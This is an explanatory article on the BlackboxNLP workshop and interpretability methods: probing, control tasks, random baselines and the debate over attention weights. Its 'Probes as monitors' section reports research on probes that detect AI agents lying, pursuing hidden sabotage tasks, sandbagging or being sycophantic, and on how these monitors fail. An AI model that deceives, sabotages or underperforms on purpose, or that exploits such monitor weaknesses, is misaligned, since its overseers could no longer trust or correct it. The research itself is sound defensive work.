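# The BlackboxNLP workshop and interpretability research in computational linguistics

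## The BlackboxNLP workshop and the field it serves

BlackboxNLP is a yearly academic workshop on the inner workings of neural networks that process language, a subject researchers usually call interpretability. It began in 2018 and takes place alongside the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for natural language processing (NLP). NLP is the branch of computer science behind machine translation, question answering and chatbots.

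Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała of Tilburg University and Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University founded the workshop. In *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), they observed that neural networks had made language systems more accurate but typically harder to understand. Earlier systems relied on symbolic structures, such as parse trees and logical formulas, that anyone with basic training in linguistics could read. A neural network relies on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody decides beforehand what any of them should stand for. The name "black box" is slightly misleading, because a researcher with a copy of the network can see every number in it but lacks an account of what the numbers do.

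The founders asked what representations and computations such networks learn. A researcher may find a representation, such as a pattern that matches a grammatical category, without knowing whether the network uses it to produce an answer. The question of when a pattern inside a model shows how the model reaches its output has come up in the workshop community's arguments over what a model encodes, what counts as an explanation of a prediction, and what makes interpretability "mechanistic".

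### What there is to look at

A language model assigns probabilities to words, most often to the next word of a text. It splits the text into words or pieces of words and gives each one a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each a set of arithmetic operations that takes in one vector per position and returns a new one for each. The model calculates its probabilities from the last layer's vectors. The vector that the model computes for a word or text at a given layer is called a *representation*, hidden state or activation.

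After "The keys to the cabinet", English requires "are" rather than "is", because the subject is "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer to the verb. To get this right consistently, a model has to carry information about "keys" past the other words, and network designs differ in how they do it.

A recurrent network reads one word at a time, and at each step t it computes a new state from the old state and the current word: h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)). The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. A BiLSTM runs two LSTMs over the text, one from left to right and one from right to left, and joins their vectors at every position. Its vector for "cabinet" carries information about "keys" and about whatever follows, so it is risky to treat that vector as representing "cabinet" alone.

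Attention moves information between positions directly. For position i, the network computes a score s(i,j) for every position j that it may consult, and turns the scores into weights:

α(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i,k))

The output at position i is the weighted average Σⱼ α(i,j)·v(j), where v(j) is a vector computed from the representation at position j. Because the weights are positive and sum to one, they look like a measure of how much each word mattered. Whether they can be interpreted that way became one of the community's main disputes.

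The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, does not use a running state. Each of its layers combines several attention operations, called heads, with a small network that processes every position separately. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. In 2018 the design was still new. According to Alishahi and colleagues, little was known about why it performed so well, and only two submissions to the first workshop examined how its encoder worked.

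Researchers can study all of this by observation alone. In an *intervention*, they change something inside the model and measure the effect on its output. In the example above, they could alter the vector at "cabinet" and check whether "are" becomes less probable and "is" more probable.

In the paper that won the 2018 best-paper award, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a recurrent language model's hidden states whether the subject was singular or plural, and traced when and where that information appeared. When the classifier was wrong, they adjusted the hidden state to make the correct classification more likely, and the model's word predictions also improved. Because the adjustment changed the model's output, this is stronger evidence that the model uses the information than the classifier's accuracy alone. Some doubt remains, since a correction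 can improve a model's predictions without reflecting how the model normally works.

### The first edition

The first workshop took place in Brussels on 1 November 2018, as part of EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), one of ACL's large annual conferences. Alishahi and colleagues counted 75 submissions, while the preface to the proceedings, BlackboxNLP (2018), gives 76. More than 600 people at EMNLP signed up to attend. The programme included three invited talks, eight shorter talks and 47 posters.

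The founders sorted the work into four kinds. In one, researchers changed a system's input and observed its behaviour. Anders Søgaard and colleagues removed punctuation from sentences and found that neural parsers handled the result worse than older parsers did. Jaap Jumelet and Dieuwke Hupkes tested a recurrent model on words like "any", which fits in "I did not eat any cookies" but not in "I ate any cookies". The model recognized the contexts that allow such words, though less reliably when the word was farther from the one that permits it, such as "not". Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks to predict verb agreement in Basque and got much lower accuracy than earlier studies had reported for English. One possible reason, among several, is that popular network designs suit English better than other languages.

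A second group of studies, including one by Giulianelli and colleagues, decoded information from representations. One such study at this first edition already found that untrained networks could score well on the same test.

Other researchers built networks that should be easier to interpret. Yiding Hao and colleagues studied networks with an added stack, a simple memory whose use researchers can plot step by step. When an LSTM controlled the stack, the network underused it, presumably because the LSTM had enough memory of its own. An interpretable component explains little if the network bypasses it, so researchers have to check that the network uses it.

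The last group trained networks on artificial languages, where the experimenter knows the rule exactly. Two teams used strings of brackets that must open and close in matching order. Their networks handled short strings but failed on strings longer than those in training. In an invited talk, Yoav Goldberg described a clearer result about two recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Most people thought they were about equally good, but small differences in their equations give them very different abilities to count. The GRU keeps the values in its memory between −1 and 1, while the LSTM has no such limit.

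The founders worried most about evaluation. Researchers had no agreed way to tell a good analysis method from a bad one, and in many submissions they only checked whether the findings looked sensible. Some asked human judges to rate explanations. Alishahi and colleagues thought this had its own problems, because an explanation can seem reasonable to a person even when the model made its decision on a different basis. Later writers call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its output.

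### Growth and format

The second edition took place on 1 August 2019 at ACL's annual meeting in Florence. The workshop returned to EMNLP in 2020 and has been held there every year since. The table lists the editions with figures in the proceedings or the ACL Anthology, the society's online archive.

| Year | Held with | Submissions | Archival papers | Extended abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | EMNLP, Brussels | 75 or 76 | 33 | 23 |
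| 2019 | ACL, Florence | – | 28 | – |
| 2020 | EMNLP, online | – | 31 | 9 |
| 2021 | EMNLP, online and in person | – | 43 | 8 |
| 2023 | EMNLP, Singapore | 66 | 29 | 17 |
| 2025 | EMNLP, Suzhou | 99 | 28 | 26 |

The numbers for 2020 and 2021 come from the prefaces to BlackboxNLP (2020) and BlackboxNLP (2021), and those for 2023 come from BlackboxNLP's *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop* (2023). The two missing editions are BlackboxNLP (2022), in Abu Dhabi, and BlackboxNLP (2024), in Miami. In 2025 the organizers also accepted three papers from a shared task, according to the preface to BlackboxNLP (2025). The proceedings give the date of that edition as 9 November, but the workshop's 2025 website gives it as 10 November.

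Submissions were the highest on record in 2025, yet the organizers published fewer full papers than in 2018. They accepted about 70% of submissions of all types in 2023 and 58% in 2025. The steady size of the proceedings is a poor measure of the field because the workshop soon stopped being the obvious place for this research. In 2020 ACL gave interpretability and analysis its own track at the main conference. The conference as a whole received 3,429 submissions that year (ACL, 2020), more than twice as many as in 2018.

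The format has hardly changed. Archival papers report finished, unpublished research in up to eight pages, go through double-blind review, with authors and reviewers anonymous to each other, and appear in the Anthology. Extended abstracts run to two pages and may describe unfinished or already published work. Authors can still publish the full study elsewhere. Since 2021 authors have also been able to submit papers with reviews from ACL Rolling Review, a central system that reviews a paper once, before its authors choose a conference or workshop. The organizers also give poster space to papers from *Findings*, a companion publication to the main conferences. The 2023 workshop included 19 of these papers and a panel on mechanistic interpretability.

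None of the founders still runs the workshop. Yonatan Belinkov, now at the Technion in Israel, has helped organize every edition since the second.

Shared tasks took longer to establish. The founders had wished for them in their report, and in 2020 the organizers tried a "shared interpretation mission", which led to one paper, on a software library. The 2025 shared task was more tightly specified. It used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), in which competitors try to locate the parts of a model responsible for a known behaviour. They could enter a track on circuits, the subsets of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour, or one on causal variables, the intermediate quantities a model is thought to compute. To be ranked, a method had to run on at least three combinations of model and task (BlackboxNLP, 2025). Two of the required combinations used a task in which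 the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the third used multiple-choice questions. The organizers judged entries on novelty as well as effectiveness.

### How the topics have shifted

The early interests persist in the later calls for papers. Formal languages, more readable architectures, decoding from representations and methods borrowed from neuroscience appear in both the 2019 call, BlackboxNLP (2019), and BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026). Much else has changed. In 2019 the organizers wanted researchers to scale up techniques from the neural-network literature of the 1990s, and by 2025 they wanted methods that scale to large language models. Adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a system fail, were listed in 2019 but not in 2025 or 2026. Mechanistic interpretability, which the organizers gloss as reverse engineering, was absent in 2019 but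 listed by 2023.

The first topic in BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025) was explanation methods such as saliency, which scores how much each input word mattered to a prediction. The 2026 list has no separate entry for them. It gives more room to how large models reason, what they memorize, where they fail, and how well researchers can steer their output by changing their internal states. It also has an entry for turning interpretability findings into practical solutions. The lists exclude nothing, so they show what the organizers hoped to attract more reliably than what they received. But the 2025 programme suggests the same shift. It included a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features), a library for finding circuits, and three abstracts on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users.

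Evaluation has been among the workshop's topics throughout. In 2019 the organizers asked how to tell whether an analysis is valid, and in 2025 they asked how to tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model. For 2026 they gave evaluation its own track.

### The 2026 reproducibility track

The call for the ninth edition, set for Budapest on 28 October 2026, introduced a special track on "Reproducibility and Reliability in Interpretability Analyses". Papers in the track could be up to six pages long. They had to repeat an established result and add to it, for example with a statistical test of the effect's size or an experiment on a model or dataset the original study had left out. BlackboxNLP particularly encouraged random baselines, reported effect sizes and tests of whether findings generalize.

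Alongside the track the organizers ran a Reproducibility Challenge, with submissions due at the end of July. BlackboxNLP (2026) offered entrants four ways to revisit a published paper:

- strengthen the baselines, including trivial and random ones, by tuning them properly or adding newer competitors
- remove parts of the method one at a time, to find out which of them produce the result
- try the method on other models, tasks or software
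- change how success is measured, for instance by asking people whether the method is of practical use

The case for the challenge rested on several findings that cast doubt on interpretability methods. Several popular methods, including probing and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Gerard Boxo and colleagues argued in 2025 that probes that seem to detect something deeper in a model may instead be picking up clues in the wording of a text. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that the errors sparse autoencoders make when they rebuild an activation change a model's output more than random errors of the same size. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that a unit in BERT, an early transformer, can seem to stand for one concept on one dataset and a different concept on another.

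Incentives were also part of the case. A study that repeats an earlier experiment with a better control is narrow by design, and reviewers at large conferences tend to prefer new methods, so such checks are hard to publish and may never be written up. The organizers said they welcomed negative results and aimed to enrich earlier work without questioning its validity, though a random baseline that matches a published result calls the interpretation of that result into question. An encouraging example came from three of the 2026 organizers, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov. They had found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders steer models well once the user selects the right features, so some of the method's poor reputation may come from how people had chosen features.

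## Probing classifiers, and the difference between encoding and using information

Probing, one of the methods behind the doubts that led to the 2026 reproducibility track, is the usual way to find out what information a model's representations contain. A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the vectors that a language model computes for it. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents parts of speech would go through four steps:

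1. Freeze the model, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, verb and so on, and save each word's vector at a chosen layer.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from some of these vectors.
4. Test the probe on vectors from sentences it has not seen.

The simplest probe is linear. It takes a vector h, computes a score for each label as Ah + b, and picks the label with the highest score. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or more hidden layers between h and the scores, so it can combine features in ways a linear probe cannot.

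High accuracy in step 4 is direct evidence that the property can be *decoded* from the vectors. Accuracy alone does not show that the model has *learned* the property, because the probe may work it out from other information in the vectors instead of just reading it off. It also does not show that the model *uses* the property to produce its output, because later layers may ignore that information. Researchers have often taken high accuracy as support for both of these stronger claims.

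### Control tasks

Knowing which word a vector stands for is often enough to guess its part of speech. "Cabinet" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can recognize "cabinet" can memorize the answer, whether or not the model distinguishes nouns from verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorize in this way. They took a standard set of 45 part-of-speech labels and gave every distinct word one of them at random. "Cabinet" might become a past-tense verb, and it would then keep that label in every sentence. Grammar and context are no help with such labels. The probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label, and it can only guess at words that were not in its training data. Hewitt and Liang then defined

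selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Two probes can have the same accuracy and very different selectivity. Suppose a model represents each word by a single number: dog 1, cat 2, bird 3, sings 7, sleeps 8, eats 9. Probe A can use only one threshold. With the threshold at 5, it labels everything below as a noun and everything above as a verb, and gets all six words right. Probe B can use any number of thresholds and also gets all six right. If the random labels for the six words are noun, verb, noun, verb, noun, verb, probe A gets at most four right (67%) with any threshold, while probe B still gets all six. Selectivity is 33 points for A and 0 for B. Probe A succeeded on the real task because the model's numbers separate the nouns from the verbs. Probe B would have succeeded with any arrangement, so its perfect score is no evidence about how the model arranges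 words.

Hewitt and Liang ran the real experiment on ELMo, a 2018 language model built on BiLSTMs. They also tested a harder task, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For the control version, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always pick the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word of the sentence. A bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words.

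| Task | Probe | Accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the large MLP's accuracy was 0.1 points higher than the linear probe's and its control accuracy was 21.6 points higher, so its slightly better score may come from memorization. The MLP was also far larger than it needed to be. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not reliably make MLPs more selective. On the dependency task, the MLP was 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe, which suggests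 that bilinear probes cannot extract some of the information about sentence structure.

Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang compared layers. A linear part-of-speech probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained BiLSTM that received the same word vectors. The second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Its accuracy alone would suggest that it had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang inferred that words are harder to recognize from the second layer, so a probe that does well there must depend more on what the model has learned from context.

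### Two objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a probe can be too powerful. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the vector. H(T|R) is unknown, but a probe's expected loss, H_q(T|R), can never be smaller. It follows that

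I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

A better probe has a lower loss, which brings this lower bound closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex, and that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it. They also asked why memorization should count against a probe, since knowing a language involves memorizing many words. They thought the control task was too unlike language because it always gives a word such as "love" the same label, even though "love" can be a noun or a verb.

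The problem with this argument is that it applies equally to almost any network, trained or not. As long as no two sentences get exactly the same vectors, a sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and doubted that probing makes sense if its aim is to measure information. They thought future work should define *ease of extraction* instead. A model's later layers can do only a limited amount of computation, so it matters whether information is in a form they can use.

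They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's. But the estimates favoured BERT in only five of eleven languages, because even strong probes could not extract all of this information from a limited amount of data.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) builds this limit into its measure, which counts only information that a chosen class of probes can use and that a baseline, such as the identity of the word, does not already supply. By this measure, parts of speech are accessible at deeper layers than researchers had thought. I think this is the right reply, because a restricted probe is a poor estimator of total information but a sensible test of what is easy to extract.

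The other objection comes from an experiment by Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022). In *Probing via Prompting*, they tested Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task. They trained a prefix of 200 vectors to go before the input of GPT-2, a transformer language model, so that the frozen model would produce the label itself, without a separate classifier. They then repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights.

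| Method | Real task, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control task, trained GPT-2 (%) | Real task, random GPT-2 (%) | Control task, random GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The prompted model scored 74.48% on the control task, which made prompting the least selective of the three methods. With random weights its score fell to 7.66%, barely better than always choosing the most common label. So control accuracy, and therefore selectivity, depends on the representations as well as on the probe.

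Control tasks remain useful despite this if their results are interpreted more modestly. Hewitt and Liang knew that a probe has to recognize words from their vectors, and their comparison of ELMo's layers depends on some layers making this easier than others. Unlike an ordinary probe, a prefix also acts through the model's own layers, so the trained model probably does some of the memorizing. For a classifier outside the model, low selectivity still means that memorization could explain a good score. But Li and colleagues found that prompting ranked worst when checked with a control task and best when checked with a random network, so reporting only one of these checks may mislead readers.

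### Random networks and the dead salmon

A control task trains the probe on randomized labels. A random-network baseline keeps the real labels but randomizes the model's weights, so it tests more directly whether the model's training is responsible for what the probe finds.

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. It uses a BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than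 chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to deal with, because a random network still gives different words different vectors, and a probe can learn which ones go with positive reviews.

The paper therefore proposes to compare a model with random versions of itself rather than with guessing. A researcher re-initializes the network B times, trains a probe on each copy, and counts the number k of copies on which the probe does at least as well as on the trained model. The p-value is

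p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The test compared the trained BERT with 100 random copies. On sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. Layers that fail the test can still contain the information, because much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers. The relevant measure is therefore how much the trained model adds.

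A third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, leaving the trained model clearly ahead by the final layers. A probe on the final layers alone would not have shown that most of the location information was already in the word vectors.

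### Testing whether the model uses the information

Passing all of these checks would not show whether the model uses what it has learned. To find out, researchers have to intervene in the model. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues did this in *Under the Hood* (2018), their prize-winning study of singular and plural verbs at the first BlackboxNLP. When their LSTM went on to prefer the wrong verb, its information about number was often already faulty at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. They therefore corrected the LSTM's state just after the subject, using a small change that reduced the classifier's error, and let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence.

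After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unmodified model gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The change made "suggests" clearly more probable. Across the test set, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The gain on ordinary sentences is larger but is weaker evidence, because it amounts to about three sentences out of 41, compared with about 18 out of 369 for the nonsense sentences.

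The researchers used the correct answer to calculate the change, so they were adding information that the model might not normally rely on. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information instead. They trained a linear probe on BERT's vectors, removed the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words from the altered vectors. Since removing any directions might hurt BERT's predictions, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

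| Property removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before (%) | After removing random directions (%) | After removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.34 | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |

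When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the model's representations, word prediction accuracy fell by 32 points, compared with less than 5 when they removed random directions. In the sentences they inspected, the model replaced many function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not reduce word prediction accuracy at all. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much removing a property affected word prediction.

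The dependency result is less informative than the size of the drop suggests, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors at random was enough to ruin its predictions.

Elazar and colleagues caution that the method removes only what a linear probe can find and may also remove correlated information. The figures above also come from the last layer, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, and removed information about phrase starts from earlier layers, that information did matter in some of the middle layers. A null result therefore shows that the model does not need the property in linear form at that layer, but the model may well have used it earlier.

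Eight years after the first workshop, researchers combine control tasks and interventions in a single study. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 reasoning tasks. They had each model reason step by step and saved its hidden states. Then they gave it the same question with an instruction to answer at once, and replaced its last hidden state with one of the saved states (activation patching). They labelled a saved state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise.

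Linear probes could tell the two kinds of state apart, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. However, states from early in the reasoning are more often recovering, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position alone. To rule this out, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes' AUROC was higher by 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, so position explains only a small part of their success. This follows the logic of Hewitt and Liang's control task, except that the probe might exploit the position rather than the word.

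To test whether the models use this information, they built a direction for each question from the average of its recovering states minus half the average of its failed states, and turned the last hidden state towards it. Llama's accuracy without written reasoning rose from 46% to 85%, and Qwen's from 52% to 86%, higher than either model reached by reasoning step by step. Part of the gain comes from the selection method, because the researchers chose the recovering states by checking which ones led to the correct answer. A single direction averaged over a whole task gave no improvement. The directions also did not come from the probes' weights, so the experiment shows that the states affect the answer, but not that the model uses the particular pattern the probes read. On one task, the probe for Qwen scored 0.52, close to chance, but the question-specific directions still raised accuracy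 to 86%.

### Probes as monitors

Many probes today are meant to help developers detect when a model is lying or sabotaging its work. A probe takes much less compute to run than a second language model that reads everything the first one writes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model states something it has reason to believe is false. They tested the probes on AI agents, some of which had instructions to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and the probe scored the agent's internal state at the answer. On one set of tests, the probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor that could see the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

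A probe can work as a monitor like this even if the agent doesn't use the information the probe detects. If sabotage reliably produces some by-product, a probe that detects the by-product will flag the sabotage when it happens. Selectivity also matters less, and Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best probe available makes sense here. One of the probes in *Telling FIBS* is a small transformer, which would be a poor choice for showing what the monitored model, rather than the probe, had computed.

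A monitor's predictions need to hold up in new situations. Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2025), in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). When they filtered out text that gave the behaviour away, such as a revealing system prompt or the model's written reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. A probe that depends on such text may fail in the cases where it would be most useful, since a person or another model could catch the other cases by reading the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues have one encouraging result. Two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one and false for the other, and a probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5% although the transcripts had the same structure.

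A probe used as an explanation has to meet a different standard. A developer who tries to stop the sabotage by removing the pattern the probe detects is assuming that the pattern helps cause the sabotage. If the pattern is only a by-product, the agent will continue the sabotage and the monitor will no longer detect it.

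## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

A probe can detect a pattern that the model doesn't use, whereas attention weights are part of the model's computation. The network multiplies each position's vector by its weight to compute the output. Even so, the prediction can be independent of the word a weight belongs to. Researchers often display the weights by shading each word of a text, which makes the darkest words look like the reasons for the prediction. By 2019, many NLP papers offered such heatmaps as explanations.

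### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain predictions, two things should be true:

- The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
- Different weights should give a different prediction. If they don't, they explain the prediction just as well as the original ones.

Their main model was a BiLSTM with a single attention operation on top that averages the word vectors into one vector, which a final layer then classifies. They trained it on film reviews, news, hospital records, question answering and other tasks.

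They tested whether the attention weights agreed with two measures of a word's importance. A word's gradient shows how strongly a small change to its input vector would change the output. Leave-one-out is the change in the output after deleting the word. They compared the resulting word rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Where the table gives two values, there is one for each class.

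| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradients | Averaging encoder, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| CNN (question answering) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The averaging encoder processes each word separately before attention combines them, and Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. A word's gradient is therefore its weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the word, which partly explains why the weights correlate highly with gradients. But the weights also agreed better with leave-one-out scores, by about 0.375 on average.

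Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights change the prediction by shuffling each text's weights among its words 100 times. The output often barely moved, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found weights that were almost as different from the originals as possible. In one negative film review, the model put the most weight on "waste", but weights that emphasized "was" instead gave the same prediction.

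The Diabetes dataset was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace think that a few words, when present, are almost enough to make the diagnosis. Yet the correlation between attention weights and gradients for these patients was only 0.38, about the same as for film reviews. This correlation, Kendall's τ, is calculated over every word in a record of nearly 2,000 words, most of them irrelevant, so it can be low even when the words that matter have the highest weights.

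Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words may add noise to τ, but they doubted that this explained the whole result, since gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. They also conceded that neither measure is a ground truth, that they had tested only a few kinds of attention, and that how high the correlation should be is subjective. They added that the model's own attention module might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights, and that a prediction might have several valid explanations.

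### Why different weights can give the same answer

In these models the predicted probability is

p = σ(Σₜ α(t)·s(t)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where α(t) is the weight on word t and s(t) is the score that the final layer would give to that word's vector alone. Take an invented two-word review, "brilliant film", with a weight of 0.9 on "brilliant" and 0.1 on "film".

| Score of "brilliant" | Score of "film" | Probability of "positive" | After swapping the weights |
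|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.938 | 0.596 |
| 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.952 | 0.948 |

If the encoder processes each word separately, "film" is weak evidence of the reviewer's opinion and gets a low score. Moving the attention weight to it leaves the model with low confidence in its prediction. In a BiLSTM, the vector for "film" also carries information about "brilliant", so it can score almost as high, and the swap barely changes the prediction. A heatmap of the swapped weights would highlight "film", although the prediction still depends on "brilliant".

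Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing, and later work supports them. Mohankumar and colleagues found in 2020 that an LSTM's vectors for different words are often very similar. When they trained the model to produce more diverse vectors, erasing the words with high attention weights changed its decisions more easily.

The shape of σ also matters. It is nearly flat when the model is confident, so a prediction of 0.998 can lose more than a quarter of its underlying score and still fall by only 0.01.

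### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation result convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with a module trained together with its other layers. Jain and Wallace had disconnected this module and chosen new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. The average film review in the data has 179 words, which leaves 179 weights to adjust to match a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, which need not be the only one.

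They proposed four tests and ran them on the tasks with two classes. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the model with equal weights on all words. Compared with learned attention, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a dataset of news articles, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, but it fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes. They dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups because attention can explain little about predictions that don't depend on it. This weakens Jain and Wallace's most striking figures, since their lowest correlations for text classification came from 20 Newsgroups.

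They retrained the model from different random seeds to measure how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights were stable on short film-review sentences (the SST dataset) but varied widely for patients without diabetes. Very different alternative weights are less surprising where the weights already vary this much. The variation also weakens the case for attention as an explanation, because the explanation a user sees would depend on the random seed.

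**A trained adversary.** Instead of choosing weights text by text, they trained a second network on the whole dataset to imitate the first one's outputs with different attention weights. For each text it minimized

(difference between outputs) − λ · (difference between attention weights)

where a larger λ pushes the weights further apart. On IMDB, with λ = 0.001, the distance between the two networks' weights reached 0.615 on a scale that ends at about 0.69, and F1 was still 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. On Diabetes the same setting reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but thought the text-by-text search had considerably exaggerated how easy.

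Finally, they trained a simpler model, a small network that processes one word at a time and combines the words using weights fixed in advance.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary, λ = 0.001 | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

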